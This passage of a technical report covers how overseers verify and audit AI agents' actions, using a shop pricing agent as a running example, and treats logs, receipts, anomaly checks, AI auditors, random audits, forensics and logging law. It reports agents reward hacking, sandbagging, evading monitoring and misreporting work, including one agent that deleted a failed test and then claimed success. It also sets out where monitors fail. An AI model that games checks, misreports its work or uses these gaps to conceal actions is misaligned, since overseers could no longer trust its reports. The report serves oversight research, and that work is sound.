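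Of the 29 runs that did not match at first, 25 differed in text about when a login expired. At least 24 of those 25 still made the same database changes as the original. The other four printed the same outputs and received the same test results, but left different data in the database. An overseer who compared only text would have raised at least 24 false alarms and missed the four runs that left different data.

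In another case, two replays matched on every check, but the same next request then changed their databases differently because their random number generators were at different points in their sequences. Exact replay therefore requires logging random values as well as model outputs.

### What zero-knowledge proofs would add

An operator could fabricate the recorded model output or secretly use a cheaper model. A zero-knowledge proof could expose this by showing whether a particular model produced the output from a given input, without revealing private information such as the model's parameters. The overseer could check the proof without running the model again.

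Proofs take a lot of time and computing power to create. Basu reports that one system, zkAgent, needs minutes to create a proof for each query, and that another, zkLLM, is thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Both typically need specialised graphics processors. Even at one minute each, proofs for the shop's 5,000 daily price changes would take 83 hours on one machine. An operator could reserve proofs for a few important decisions.

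A proof would still not show that the price changed. If the model wrote "I set the price to 16.50" without calling the database, the proof would show only that the model wrote those words. Receipts address whether a tool call supports the claim, and an overseer could use both.

### When the outside system is wrong or keeps no record

All these methods can fail if the outside system is compromised. The marketplace could sign a receipt for 16.50, store 16.50 in its database and show customers 15.00. The receipt would be valid, and both the state comparison and the replay would match the database. Basu and Maxwell explicitly exclude tools that return false information. In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims the checker labelled "fully verified" were correct, and most of the errors came from tools that returned wrong data.

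Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate the same limit in *PeerReview* with a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Replay cannot reveal the error because the false reading is an input. An investigator would need another source, such as a nearby station or a satellite image. For the shop, that source could be customers' order confirmations or the payment provider's records. Figuera similarly suggests looking for receipts from every service a real action would have involved. But two services that copy the price from the same database do not provide independent evidence of it.

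If the outside system keeps no history, the overseer has to collect evidence while the event is happening. A program that loads the shop's public page once a minute has a two-in-three chance of seeing a price of 15.00 that lasts forty seconds. Loading the page the next day would reveal nothing about that price. If nobody bought the item at 15.00 and nobody saved the page, the overseer may not be able to tell whether customers ever saw it at that price.

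## How can rare illegitimate changes be found among many legitimate ones?

Software can verify receipts for all of the shop's 5,000 daily price changes in seconds, but receipts leave some questions unanswered. A person who spent five minutes investigating each change would need more than 400 hours to get through one day's changes, so the overseer needs an automatic check that picks out the few worth a closer look. Such a check can compare each change with a list of approved states, a learned model of normal behaviour, or invariants, which are rules that every legitimate state or change must satisfy.

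### Lists of approved states

*A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) calls Tripwire, which Kim and Spafford released in 1992, perhaps the most notable file-integrity monitoring tool. Tripwire periodically checks important files against stored information about them, so it can catch previously unseen kinds of alteration. One weakness is delay, which Peddoju and colleagues also found in newer tools, according to *Fingerprinting of Machines in Critical Systems for Integrity Monitoring and Verification* (2024).

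Routine updates cause a bigger problem. *SLEUTH* (2018), which describes an attack-detection program, includes a test on four ordinary Linux servers. Over three to five days, security updates and one upgrade of 110 software packages changed several thousand program and script files. Checking files against a list made before the updates would have raised an alarm for every changed file on the list.

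The software's publisher can supply the new list entries. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) proposes including a digital signature for each file in the update, so that a monitor can accept any new file with a valid signature. Some updates also run scripts that edit files already on the machine, and the edited files no longer match their signatures. To fix this, the paper proposes making each script's effects predictable and signing the predicted result in advance.

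Nobody can do this for an agent that chooses prices in response to the market. The manager could approve all 181 prices from 16.20 to 18.00, but would have to replace the list whenever the reference price changed.

### Learned pictures of normal behaviour

A learned baseline replaces the list with statistics. A program analyzes past changes, including their size, their timing and the account that made them, and flags new ones that look unusual. Suppose the shop's price cuts have averaged 3%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The program might flag any cut above 6%, three standard deviations above the average. The agent can then set unlisted prices, as long as the cuts are a familiar size.

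The baseline goes out of date when legitimate behaviour changes. If the manager starts a sale and the agent makes hundreds of permitted 9% cuts, each one raises an alarm. Retraining the program on recent data stops the alarms, but it also makes the program treat any recent misconduct as normal. An agent that wrongly cut prices by 1% a week would have lowered them by 18% after 20 weeks, and a baseline retrained every week might never flag any of the cuts. Retraining less often makes this less likely but leaves the baseline out of date for longer. The overseer could retrain only on changes that a person has confirmed as legitimate, but this brings back much of the manual work.

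Even an up-to-date baseline can only show whether behaviour is unusual, not whether anyone authorized it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, compares an agent with a "behavioural twin". Both run the same script in the same way and connect to a remote service in the same pattern, but only the agent's service is a language model. A detector that looks only at behaviour must flag both or neither. If it also checks which service each one connects to, it can flag the agent alone. Whether the agent is permitted still depends on the company's policy.

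Another option is to compare agents with each other instead of with their own past. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that looks for behaviour much more common in one group of agents than in others and shows it to a person, who decides whether it is misconduct. Nobody has to define the misconduct beforehand. The tool revealed that a coding benchmark, Commit0, had left its answers where agents could find them, which had inflated five models' scores. In the shop, this comparison would not raise alarms over a sale that affected all agents equally, but it would also miss misconduct they all shared.

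### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that must stay true while everything else changes. A state invariant, I(s), applies to a state s, such as the rule that the number of units in stock must never be negative. A transition invariant, R(s, e, s′), applies to an event e that turns state s into state s′. If the first state satisfies I, and every event that R allows preserves I, then every later state satisfies I, however many changes there are.

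The shop needs a transition invariant requiring each new price to be at or above the price floor in force when the database accepts it. A state invariant comparing current prices with the current floor would wrongly flag a legitimate existing price of 16.50 after the manager raised the reference from 18.00 to 20.00. It would also miss the breach in the original dispute, because the events lead to the same state in either order.

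*SLEUTH* tested one such rule, which trusted files that the system's package installer wrote when the standard update commands had started the installer. The rule covered more than 10,000 downloaded files, and running them caused no false alarms. But the rule doesn't check what a file contains, so it would also trust a malicious file that came through the approved update route.

The table compares the three checks on four changes in the shop. The approved list contains only that morning's prices.

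| Change | Approved list | Learned baseline | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary, permitted cut from 18.40 to 17.90 | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| A permitted 50% cut, after the manager halves the reference for a clearance | False alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| A cut from 17.00 to 16.50 while the floor is 18.00 | Correct alarm | Missed | Correct alarm |
| A price above the floor that favours one customer, which shop policy forbids | Correct alarm | Possibly caught | Missed, unless someone has written a rule for it |

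The list catches both illegitimate changes only because it flags everything. Invariants produce few false alarms if the rules are accurate, but they miss misconduct that their authors did not foresee. It makes sense to apply invariants to every change and use a learned baseline to look for problems that no rule covers. Once investigators confirm a new kind of misconduct, they can often write an invariant for it.

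### The base-rate problem

The miss rate and the false alarm rate describe how well a check performs. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models that look for misbehaviour, defines the miss rate as the share of bad cases that a monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate as the share of good cases that it wrongly flags. The most important number for an investigator is the share of alarms that are genuine, which depends on both rates and on the base rate, meaning how common illegitimate changes are.

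Suppose 10 of the shop's 100,000 most recent changes, about 20 days' work, are illegitimate. A check catches 99% of illegitimate changes and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |

The check raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of alarms are genuine. In general, if π is the share of changes that are illegitimate, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

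share of alarms that are genuine = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

On a test set with equal numbers of legitimate and illegitimate changes, π is 0.5 and 99% of the same check's alarms are correct. A good result on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well the check will perform in the shop.

Catching all 10 illegitimate changes instead of 9.9 would barely help. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

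| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 91% |

A second check can achieve a similar reduction. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 9.8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. Independence is hard to achieve, because two programs that both flag large price cuts will wrongly flag the same clearance sale. A better second check uses different evidence, such as the database's record of the approval.

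At five minutes per alarm, the original 1,010 alarms would take about 84 hours to investigate, or just over four hours a day. Staff who find nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100 may start dismissing alarms without looking. False alarms do even more harm if each one interrupts someone. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that a detector that interrupts every software build will lose its users' trust within a day.

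An operator could also abuse a good detector. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that a monitor could help someone find failed runs and quietly drop them instead of escalating them. It recommends treating the alerts as part of the audit trail, so that overseers can see if anyone removes or filters them. In the shop, the alarm program could record each alarm in the tamper-evident log before any employee sees the alarm.

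### AI models as auditors

AI models can read far more traces than people can. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* discusses how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses AI tools to find cheating in its own tests of agents. To measure how reliable such tools are, researchers need traces whose correct labels they already know.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a collection of this kind called MALT. It contains 10,919 traces of agents working on software and research tasks, of which people reviewed 2,690. They judged 1,014 of these benign and found notable behaviour in the other 1,676. METR concentrated on two kinds of misconduct:

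- Reward hacking is getting a good score in an unintended way, for example by bypassing a task's constraints.
- Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability. METR found no severe natural examples, so it mostly instructed a model to sandbag and then edited references to the instruction out of the model's recorded reasoning.

An auditor model read each trace in pieces and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Lowering the score needed to trigger an alarm catches more misconduct but flags more benign traces. METR estimated that its staff could cope with false alarms on 5% of benign traces. At that false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the auditor had little effect on detection of reward hacking but reduced detection of sandbagging, which may leave no sign in the agent's output.

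Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test in October 2026. They used two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the false alarm rate again at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Compared with METR's results, detection clearly improved for reward hacking but barely changed for sandbagging.

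Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the traces. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have changed this, but kept METR's wording so the studies would be comparable. An overseer who uses AI auditors should count refused traces as unreviewed, not clean.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable when an overseer must catch nearly every case, because detecting more cases also produces many more false alarms. They still consider the models extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

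*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) gives realistic base rates from 8,600 real coding sessions, studied for the research organisation Transluce. Severe cases of misrepresenting success occurred in around 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then said it had converted the tests.

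If 200 of 10,000 traces contain misconduct, an auditor that catches 87% of them with a 5% false alarm rate will flag 174 bad traces and 490 benign ones. About a quarter of its alarms will be correct, and it will miss 26 bad traces. If only one of the 10,000 traces were bad, the auditor would raise about 500 false alarms and might still miss the bad one.

To estimate how common misconduct is, the overseer doesn't need to know which alarms are genuine. If a is the share of all traces that the auditor flags, the formula is

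π = (a − f) / (d − f).

In the example, a is 6.64%, so π = (0.0664 − 0.05) / (0.87 − 0.05) = 2%, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to the false alarm rate, f. If the overseer believed f was 4%, the estimate would be 3.2%, and if they believed it was 6%, the estimate would be 0.8%. The overseer therefore has to measure the error rates on a hand-checked sample of their own traces. For misconduct as rare as one case in 10,000, even a tiny error in f would make the estimate useless.

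The published detection rates may also be too optimistic. METR warns that its instructed examples are often obvious and that agents could be much better at avoiding detection. Its auditors also missed some plain cases. In one, an agent interfered with the measurement of its program's speed, but the auditor gave a suspicion score of 0 and reported no attempted cheating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied heavily on AI analysts and cautions that these analysts may have made errors its investigators did not catch. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether models favour others from the same company.

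### Random sampling

Random sampling does not depend on knowing what misconduct looks like. The overseer selects some actions at random and investigates each one thoroughly, using approvals, receipts and outside records. If each action has an independent chance s of selection, and k actions are illegitimate, then

chance of selecting at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

For a sample of 1%, s is 0.01:

| Illegitimate actions | Chance of selecting at least one |
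|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Sampling, like random checks of log roots, works well for detecting frequent misconduct but poorly for finding a single serious case. Even with 100 illegitimate actions, a 1% sample contains only one of them on average, so the overseer would still have to look for the rest. The overseer would have to check about 26% of all changes, or 26,000, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 illegitimate changes in the earlier example.

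A clean sample also puts a limit on how common misconduct is likely to be. If the overseer checks 1,000 random changes out of 100,000 and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% are illegitimate, which still allows for almost 300 illegitimate changes.

These figures assume that investigators recognise every illegitimate action they examine. If they recognise only 80%, the chance of catching at least one of 100 falls from 63% to 55%. The chance is only 1% if the overseer checks 1% of days instead of 1% of actions and all 100 illegitimate actions happened on the same day.

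An overseer can find more illegitimate changes by checking risky actions more often. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 changes are unusually large cuts, and five of the 10 illegitimate changes are among them. Checking all 1,000 would find those five, while a random sample of the same size would find 0.1 on average. The overseer still needs to check some of the other changes at random, because otherwise an agent that knew the threshold could avoid scrutiny by making smaller cuts.

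Because the agent's log may omit actions, the auditor should draw the sample from the database's own numbered list of price updates.

### When do rare audits deter misconduct?

Random checks might prevent misconduct even when they would catch little of it, if the penalty is large enough. In the standard economic argument, a 1% chance of a penalty worth 1,000 cancels out a gain of 10. Penalties for people can only be so severe, but the company that trains an AI agent can set penalties of any size in the agent's training objective, so very rare audits might seem sufficient.

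Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse this idea mathematically. They find that rare audits deter every type of agent in their model if three conditions hold:

1. Evidence of the violation survives any attempt to conceal it.
2. The agent cannot learn before it acts whether an audit will take place.
3. The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

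A simplified version of their result shows why surviving evidence matters so much. Let G be the agent's gain from a violation after any cost of concealing it, S the penalty, and q the chance that an audit finds usable evidence. The probability of an audit, p, then has to satisfy

p > G / (qS).

If an agent gains 10 from a violation and loses 1,000 when caught, the overseer has to audit more than 1% of actions to deter it, provided the evidence always survives. If the evidence survives one time in ten, the overseer has to audit more than 10%. If it never survives, no audit rate or penalty is enough, and the overseer has to protect the evidence better, make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains from the violation.

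The second condition matters because even a large penalty won't deter an agent that knows it will not be audited. Gans and Holden show that if an agent can spend resources to find out whether it will be audited, there is a minimum audit rate that larger penalties cannot reduce.

The third condition fails when the worst outcome for the agent is losing credit for the task. If an agent cannot complete a task by permitted means, stopping earns nothing, so it loses nothing by trying a forbidden method. Giving some credit for stopping and reporting the problem would give the agent something to lose.

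More auditing can also make the results harder to interpret. In the model, it deters some violations but leads the remaining violators to conceal more, so audits can catch a smaller share of them. An overseer who doubles the number of audits and finds fewer violations therefore cannot assume that misconduct fell as much.

All of this is theoretical and assumes that the agent understands and responds to the audit rules. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty that exists only on paper may not change which action an agent prefers. Even when a training objective penalises an action, the trained model may not have learned to avoid it.

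The shop can meet the first two conditions more nearly by fixing the evidence before anyone knows what the auditor will check:

1. At the end of each day, the operator sends the log's root to independent witnesses.
2. The database's owner separately commits to the day's list of price updates.
3. The auditor then draws random update numbers on a machine that neither the agent nor the operator can access.
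4. The operator supplies the matching log entries with inclusion proofs, and the auditor compares them with approvals and outside records.
5. The auditor counts any entry that the operator cannot produce as a failed check, not as a reason to draw another number.

Without the last step, an operator could replace a missing entry with a new draw and so avoid every audit that might expose a problem.

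## What do forensic and legal standards require of agent records?

An audit that uncovers a suspicious price change may lead to a dispute before a regulator or a court. Digital forensics is the practice of collecting and analysing computer evidence so that it can withstand challenge in such a dispute. It relies on a chain of custody, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it.

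### From identification to presentation

Investigators can draw on several long-standing guides. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 covers the early steps, from identifying digital evidence to preserving it. NIST's SP 800-86 continues through examination, analysis and reporting. RFC 3227, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2002, gives practical advice on collecting evidence. For the disputed price of 16.50, the steps would be:

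1. **Identification.** The investigator lists the places that may hold evidence, such as the harness's log, the price database, the approval system, the marketplace and the agent's memory files.
2. **Collection or acquisition.** In ISO/IEC 27037, collection means taking the device itself and acquisition means copying its data. An agent that runs in the cloud usually allows only a copy.
3. **Preservation.** The investigator hashes each copy, stores it where nobody can edit it, and works on a duplicate.
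4. **Examination and analysis.** The investigator extracts the relevant entries and works out what happened, noting the tools used so that someone else can repeat the work.
5. **Presentation.** The investigator reports the findings, their limits and the custody record.

Under RFC 3227, the custody record should show who found, collected and handled the evidence, where and when they did so, how they stored it, and how it passed from one person to another. Investigators should also note how much each machine's clock differs from standard time. In the shop, this would reveal that the approval system's clock was three seconds fast.

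RFC 3227 also advises investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. On an ordinary computer, they would start with the processor's registers and memory, then collect temporary files, disks and finally archives. They should not shut the machine down until they finish, because a shutdown erases its memory and may trigger programs that delete evidence.

### What does a hash taken at collection prove?

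Suppose someone falsifies the shop's log on Monday by changing 16.50 to 18.00. On Tuesday, an investigator copies the log and hashes the copy. Six months later, a court's expert hashes the copy again and gets the same result. The match shows that nobody has changed the copy since Tuesday, but it can't be used to detect Monday's edit, because the investigator copied the log after that edit.

An earlier hash, such as a root that a witness had signed on Sunday and that covered the 16.50 entry, would expose the edit. The investigator should also sign the copy's hash and give it to another party on the day of collection, so that nobody can replace both the copy and its hash unnoticed.

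The investigator can show that an exported copy of the shop's live database is intact, but cannot confirm it by exporting the data again, because legitimate price changes will have given the new export a different hash.

### Preserving an agent that keeps changing

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that the older guides remain useful but do not describe AI evidence in enough detail. They adapt RFC 3227's advice into an order for AI systems, from the most short-lived evidence to the most stable:

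| Order | Evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculations in the memory of the AI chips | New requests overwrite them |
| 2 | The assembled context, meaning everything the model received for one request | It usually disappears with the request unless the harness logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Someone must already be capturing them |
| 4 | Working memory of the harness and related programs | Few tools can interpret it |
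| 5 | Logs of requests and replies | The operator may never have turned them on |
| 6 | Document collections that the agent searches | They change as people add and remove documents |
| 7 | Saved traces and the agent's memory | Not every harness saves them |
| 8 | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Usually only the provider has them |
| 9 | Training data and the model's development history | Usually only the developer has them |

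An investigator who arrives after an incident will usually be too late to collect the evidence in the top three rows, so the operator has to arrange beforehand to capture it. The investigator often can't get the most stable evidence either, because it belongs to another company.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how investigators' access affects what they can conclude. In it, a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine its training data and trace the behaviour to poisoned examples. The firm can show that a suspicious document in the agent's search collection does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. An outside regulator can show only that the harmful advice was systematic. The provider has since updated the model, so the regulator cannot test the version that gave the advice.

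They therefore propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an agent's behaviour and the exact model version, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. A model name in a log is weaker evidence, since a provider may change a hosted model without changing its name. They have not tested their framework on real investigations.

For the 16.50 price, an overseer would need to preserve the following items together:

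| Item | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| Trace, with full tool requests and results | What the agent tried to do and what came back |
| Assembled context, including instructions and retrieved documents | What information the model had |
| Memory files, with their versions | What the agent had stored from earlier work |
| Configuration, tool definitions and permissions | What the agent was able to do |
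| Model version and settings | Which model made the choice |
| Approvals and rules, with their versions | Whether the price was authorized |
| Receipts and the outside system's own history | Whether the price changed |
| Harness version, log format, clock errors and public keys | How to read and check everything else |

Copies made at different times can mislead an investigator, as with databases copied one after another. Suppose the harness changed the reference price in the agent's memory file from 20.00 to 18.00 an hour after the agent acted. An investigator who copied the file the next day might conclude that the agent already had the lower price when it acted. To prevent this, the harness could log a hash of each item with every action and save a new copy whenever the hash changed. The investigator could then sign a single list of all the copies, with their hashes, sources and collection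 times.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, divide responsibility for agent records among several parties. Agent developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. The organisations that deploy agents should protect the logs, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep those agents' records consistent.

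Even a large collection of records may not answer the question at issue. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that having logs means having enough evidence. The proposed remedy is to check separately whether the records establish eight things:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what the action covered
- which policy applied
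- the basis for the decision
- which data and resources the action touched
- the stage of the system's life at which it happened
- how strongly the evidence has been verified

In the Replit case, the records document the deletion, but Solozobov found that no single record shows which rules authorized it. Solozobov tried the method on 140 synthetic scenarios and three public incidents and found the evidence between 53.6% and 100% complete. These figures describe how the program behaves and don't indicate how complete agent records usually are.

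### What can investigators recover from OpenClaw?

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out a series of actions, and saved a copy of the disk after each one. They then compared consecutive copies to see which files each action had created, changed or deleted. They also read OpenClaw's source code to find where it stored data.

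| Question | Evidence they found | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Session transcripts that match tool calls with results | A tool's result may be false |
| What did the user request? | Messages and times, with the sender's identity in some apps | Not every app supplies the same details |
| What did the agent know? | Memory files, and some earlier versions in the transcripts | OpenClaw does not save the full assembled context |
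| Why did it act? | Reasoning text from the model | Some providers return only a summary, which may not reflect the real reasons |
| How was it set up? | Settings files and older backups | The backups give only approximate dates for changes |

OpenClaw also keeps separate runtime logs, which investigators can compare with the transcripts. A tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may be a sign of tampering. However, OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when its logger starts or when someone changes the logging settings. An investigator who restarts the assistant to see what it does could therefore delete the logs needed for the comparison.

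The transcripts can also mislead a careless reader. When the main agent delegates work to a helper, the helper's transcript labels the request as coming from a "user", although no person wrote it. Transcripts can contain reasoning and tool results that the user never saw, so they don't show what the user knew.

Repeating an action did not always leave the same evidence. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. A missing scheduled job therefore doesn't prove that the user never asked for a reminder. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs.

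The study covered one version of fast-changing software on one operating system. Gruber and Hilgert did not examine the computer's working memory or network traffic, or test how long the evidence lasts. They sorted the evidence into five categories (reasoning, configuration, knowledge, communication and actions). They found that these categories also fitted published results on two other AI systems, but did not examine those systems directly.

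### Checking evidence from several organisations

An investigator may also need evidence of an exchange between different companies' agents. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) describes a program that preserves such evidence for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents find each other and exchange tasks. The program saves selected records and the links between them, combines their hashes in a Merkle tree, and signs the root together with a hash of the whole collection. An investigator can later check the collection without access to either company's systems.

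The verifier first checks the signature and hashes. It rejects a collection that fails these integrity checks or has serious structural errors. Otherwise, it interprets the records and reports whether they are consistent, point to an anomaly or are inconclusive.

Alshammari and colleagues tested six kinds of problem, such as an agent choosing an impostor that resembled a trusted agent, or fetching data from a forbidden address. For each kind, they ran 20 exchanges with the problem and 20 without it. The verifier found all 120 problems, identified the right record each time and raised no false alarms. The median check took 1.61 milliseconds.

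The 240 runs consist of 12 scenarios repeated 20 times each. The model chose the same action in every repetition of a scenario, so the results are less broad than the number of runs suggests. The researchers also designed both the scenarios and the rules for detecting them. They did not systematically alter signed collections to test whether the verifier would detect the changes, so the claim that it detects tampering rests on the cryptographic design.

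A signature, like a hash taken at collection, protects evidence only from the moment the program signs it. It does not protect against the program missing events or capturing false records. Someone could also substitute an older collection with a valid signature, unless the investigator has an independent record of which collection to expect. To check a signature years later, the investigator needs the signer's old public key and a record of whether anyone had revoked it. Alshammari and colleagues leave legal custody and admissibility outside the scope of their work.

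### Machine-generated records in US courts

A party that wants to use an agent's log in a US federal court first has to authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the party claims it is. One way to authenticate a machine-generated record is to describe the system that produced it and show that the system produces accurate results.

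Since December 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person to provide this evidence in a written certificate, so the party offering a record usually doesn't need to call a witness to authenticate it. That party must notify its opponent beforehand and make the record and certificate available for inspection.

| Rule | What the certificate covers | Example from the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
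| 902(13) | A system that produces accurate results generated the record | An engineer explains how the database logs price changes | Whether the manager authorized this change |
| 902(14) | A copy matches the original data, usually because their hashes match | An investigator compares the hash of the log with that of the copy | Whether the original log was true |

An agent's trace contains several kinds of record, and a certificate that suits one may not suit another. An engineer may be able to certify that the harness accurately records tool calls and their results. Certifying that the agent's closing message is accurate would be much harder, because agents often misreport their work. But the engineer could certify that the agent produced that message, which would be enough if the dispute were about what the agent told a customer.

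An authenticated record can still face a hearsay objection. Hearsay rules restrict the use of statements made outside court, and they apply to statements by people. Courts therefore generally do not treat fully automatic output as hearsay, but a manager's message in the same trace is a person's statement and may need an exception to be admitted.

Admissibility is also different from truth. If a court admits the harness's entry "price set to 16.50", the judge or jury may consider it as evidence, but they don't have to believe it. The marketplace's records might show that the price never changed. A court may also exclude a true record because nobody can explain where it came from.

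In August 2025, US rule-makers published a proposed Rule 707, which would set stricter requirements for some machine-generated evidence. Public comment closed in February 2026. The rule would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The output would have to meet the reliability standards for experts, including sufficient data and a reliable method applied reliably to the case. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

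In the shop, the rule might cover an AI auditor's conclusion that a trace shows misconduct, but probably not a database entry that only records a price. Under the normal timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027, so the existing rules still apply. The rule-makers also drafted a provision on suspected AI fabrications but did not publish it for comment in 2025.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

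The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary shop's pricing agent would probably not be one of them. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

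- identifying risks and substantial changes to the system
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

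Under the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months under Article 26(6), according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide. If the provider holds the agent's trace and the deployer holds the database's history, an investigator may need both.

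The Act leaves most technical choices open. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or independent recorders, and it sets no test for whether a log is complete. It also does not explicitly require tamper-evident logs, although Bengio and colleagues describe regulators and standards bodies as converging on them.

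An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), entered into force on 27 July. An updated copy of *Article 12* gives these new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems classified by their use, under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
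| Systems covered by product-safety law, under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 12 and the retention duties. The Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, which may be one reason some papers still give that date for the logging duties.

### How well does the Agent Audit Trail meet these needs?

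Sharif's proposed log format, Agent Audit Trail, is one attempt to supply the missing detail. Sharif published a revised version on 19 August 2026, more than three weeks after the amendment took effect, but it still gives August 2026 as the start of the logging duties. It also misdescribes Article 12, for example by attributing the six-month retention period to it instead of to Article 19, and by treating the minimum fields for biometric systems as general requirements.

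The revision adds a field that shows whether the recorder wrote an entry before, during or after the action. In high-risk systems, every action that changes outside data needs one entry before it, with the authorization decision, and one after it, with the result. This helps readers distinguish a permission check from an explanation added later. Readers have to check the timing field because "success" in the earlier entry means only that the action was allowed to proceed.

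| Need | What the format provides | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting altered entries | A hash chain, with optional signatures and outside timestamps | A required outside copy of the final hash |
| Completeness | A recommendation that higher-trust agents use an independent recorder | A required comparison with an outside count of actions |
| Authorization | An entry before the action in high-risk systems | Proof that the approval was still valid when the action took effect |
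| The agent's state | An optional model name and a recommended hash of the configuration | A required copy of its memory and assembled context |
| Truth | Hashes of tool requests and replies | The original data and a receipt from the outside system |

Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter entries, but this may not be true if the same company runs both the recorder and the agent. The draft recommends that someone other than the agent's operator keep an append-only copy, and that the two copies be compared hourly or daily.

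Storage would not be a serious obstacle for the shop. It would write 10,000 entries a day, two for each of its 5,000 daily price changes. Sharif estimates that these would take up 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year before compression. This estimate excludes the original requests and replies, which the draft requires operators to store elsewhere if they keep them.

The format is not an adopted standard. The Sharif draft's status page lists the original version as an individual Internet-Draft, a working document its author submitted to the IETF. The draft's "Standards Track" label describes Sharif's aim, not a decision by the IETF. The revised version will expire in February 2027 unless Sharif updates it or another document replaces it. A company could use the format now, but that alone would not show that it complied with the AI Act.

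### Permanent logs and data deletion

A log that keeps every entry forever can conflict with the right to erasure in Article 17 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Suppose the entry for 16.50 names the customer who negotiated that price, and the customer asks the shop to delete the data. The right has exceptions, including data the shop needs for a legal claim or must keep by law. The shop might keep the entry while the price is in dispute, with access limited to the people handling the case. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not justify keeping personal data indefinitely.

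Sharif's answer is to replace a deleted entry with a "tombstone" that keeps its identifier, time and place in the chain. In the earlier hash-chain example, erasing entry 2 would break its link to entry 3. The tombstone therefore stores the original hash, 7be2, so that a verifier can accept the break.

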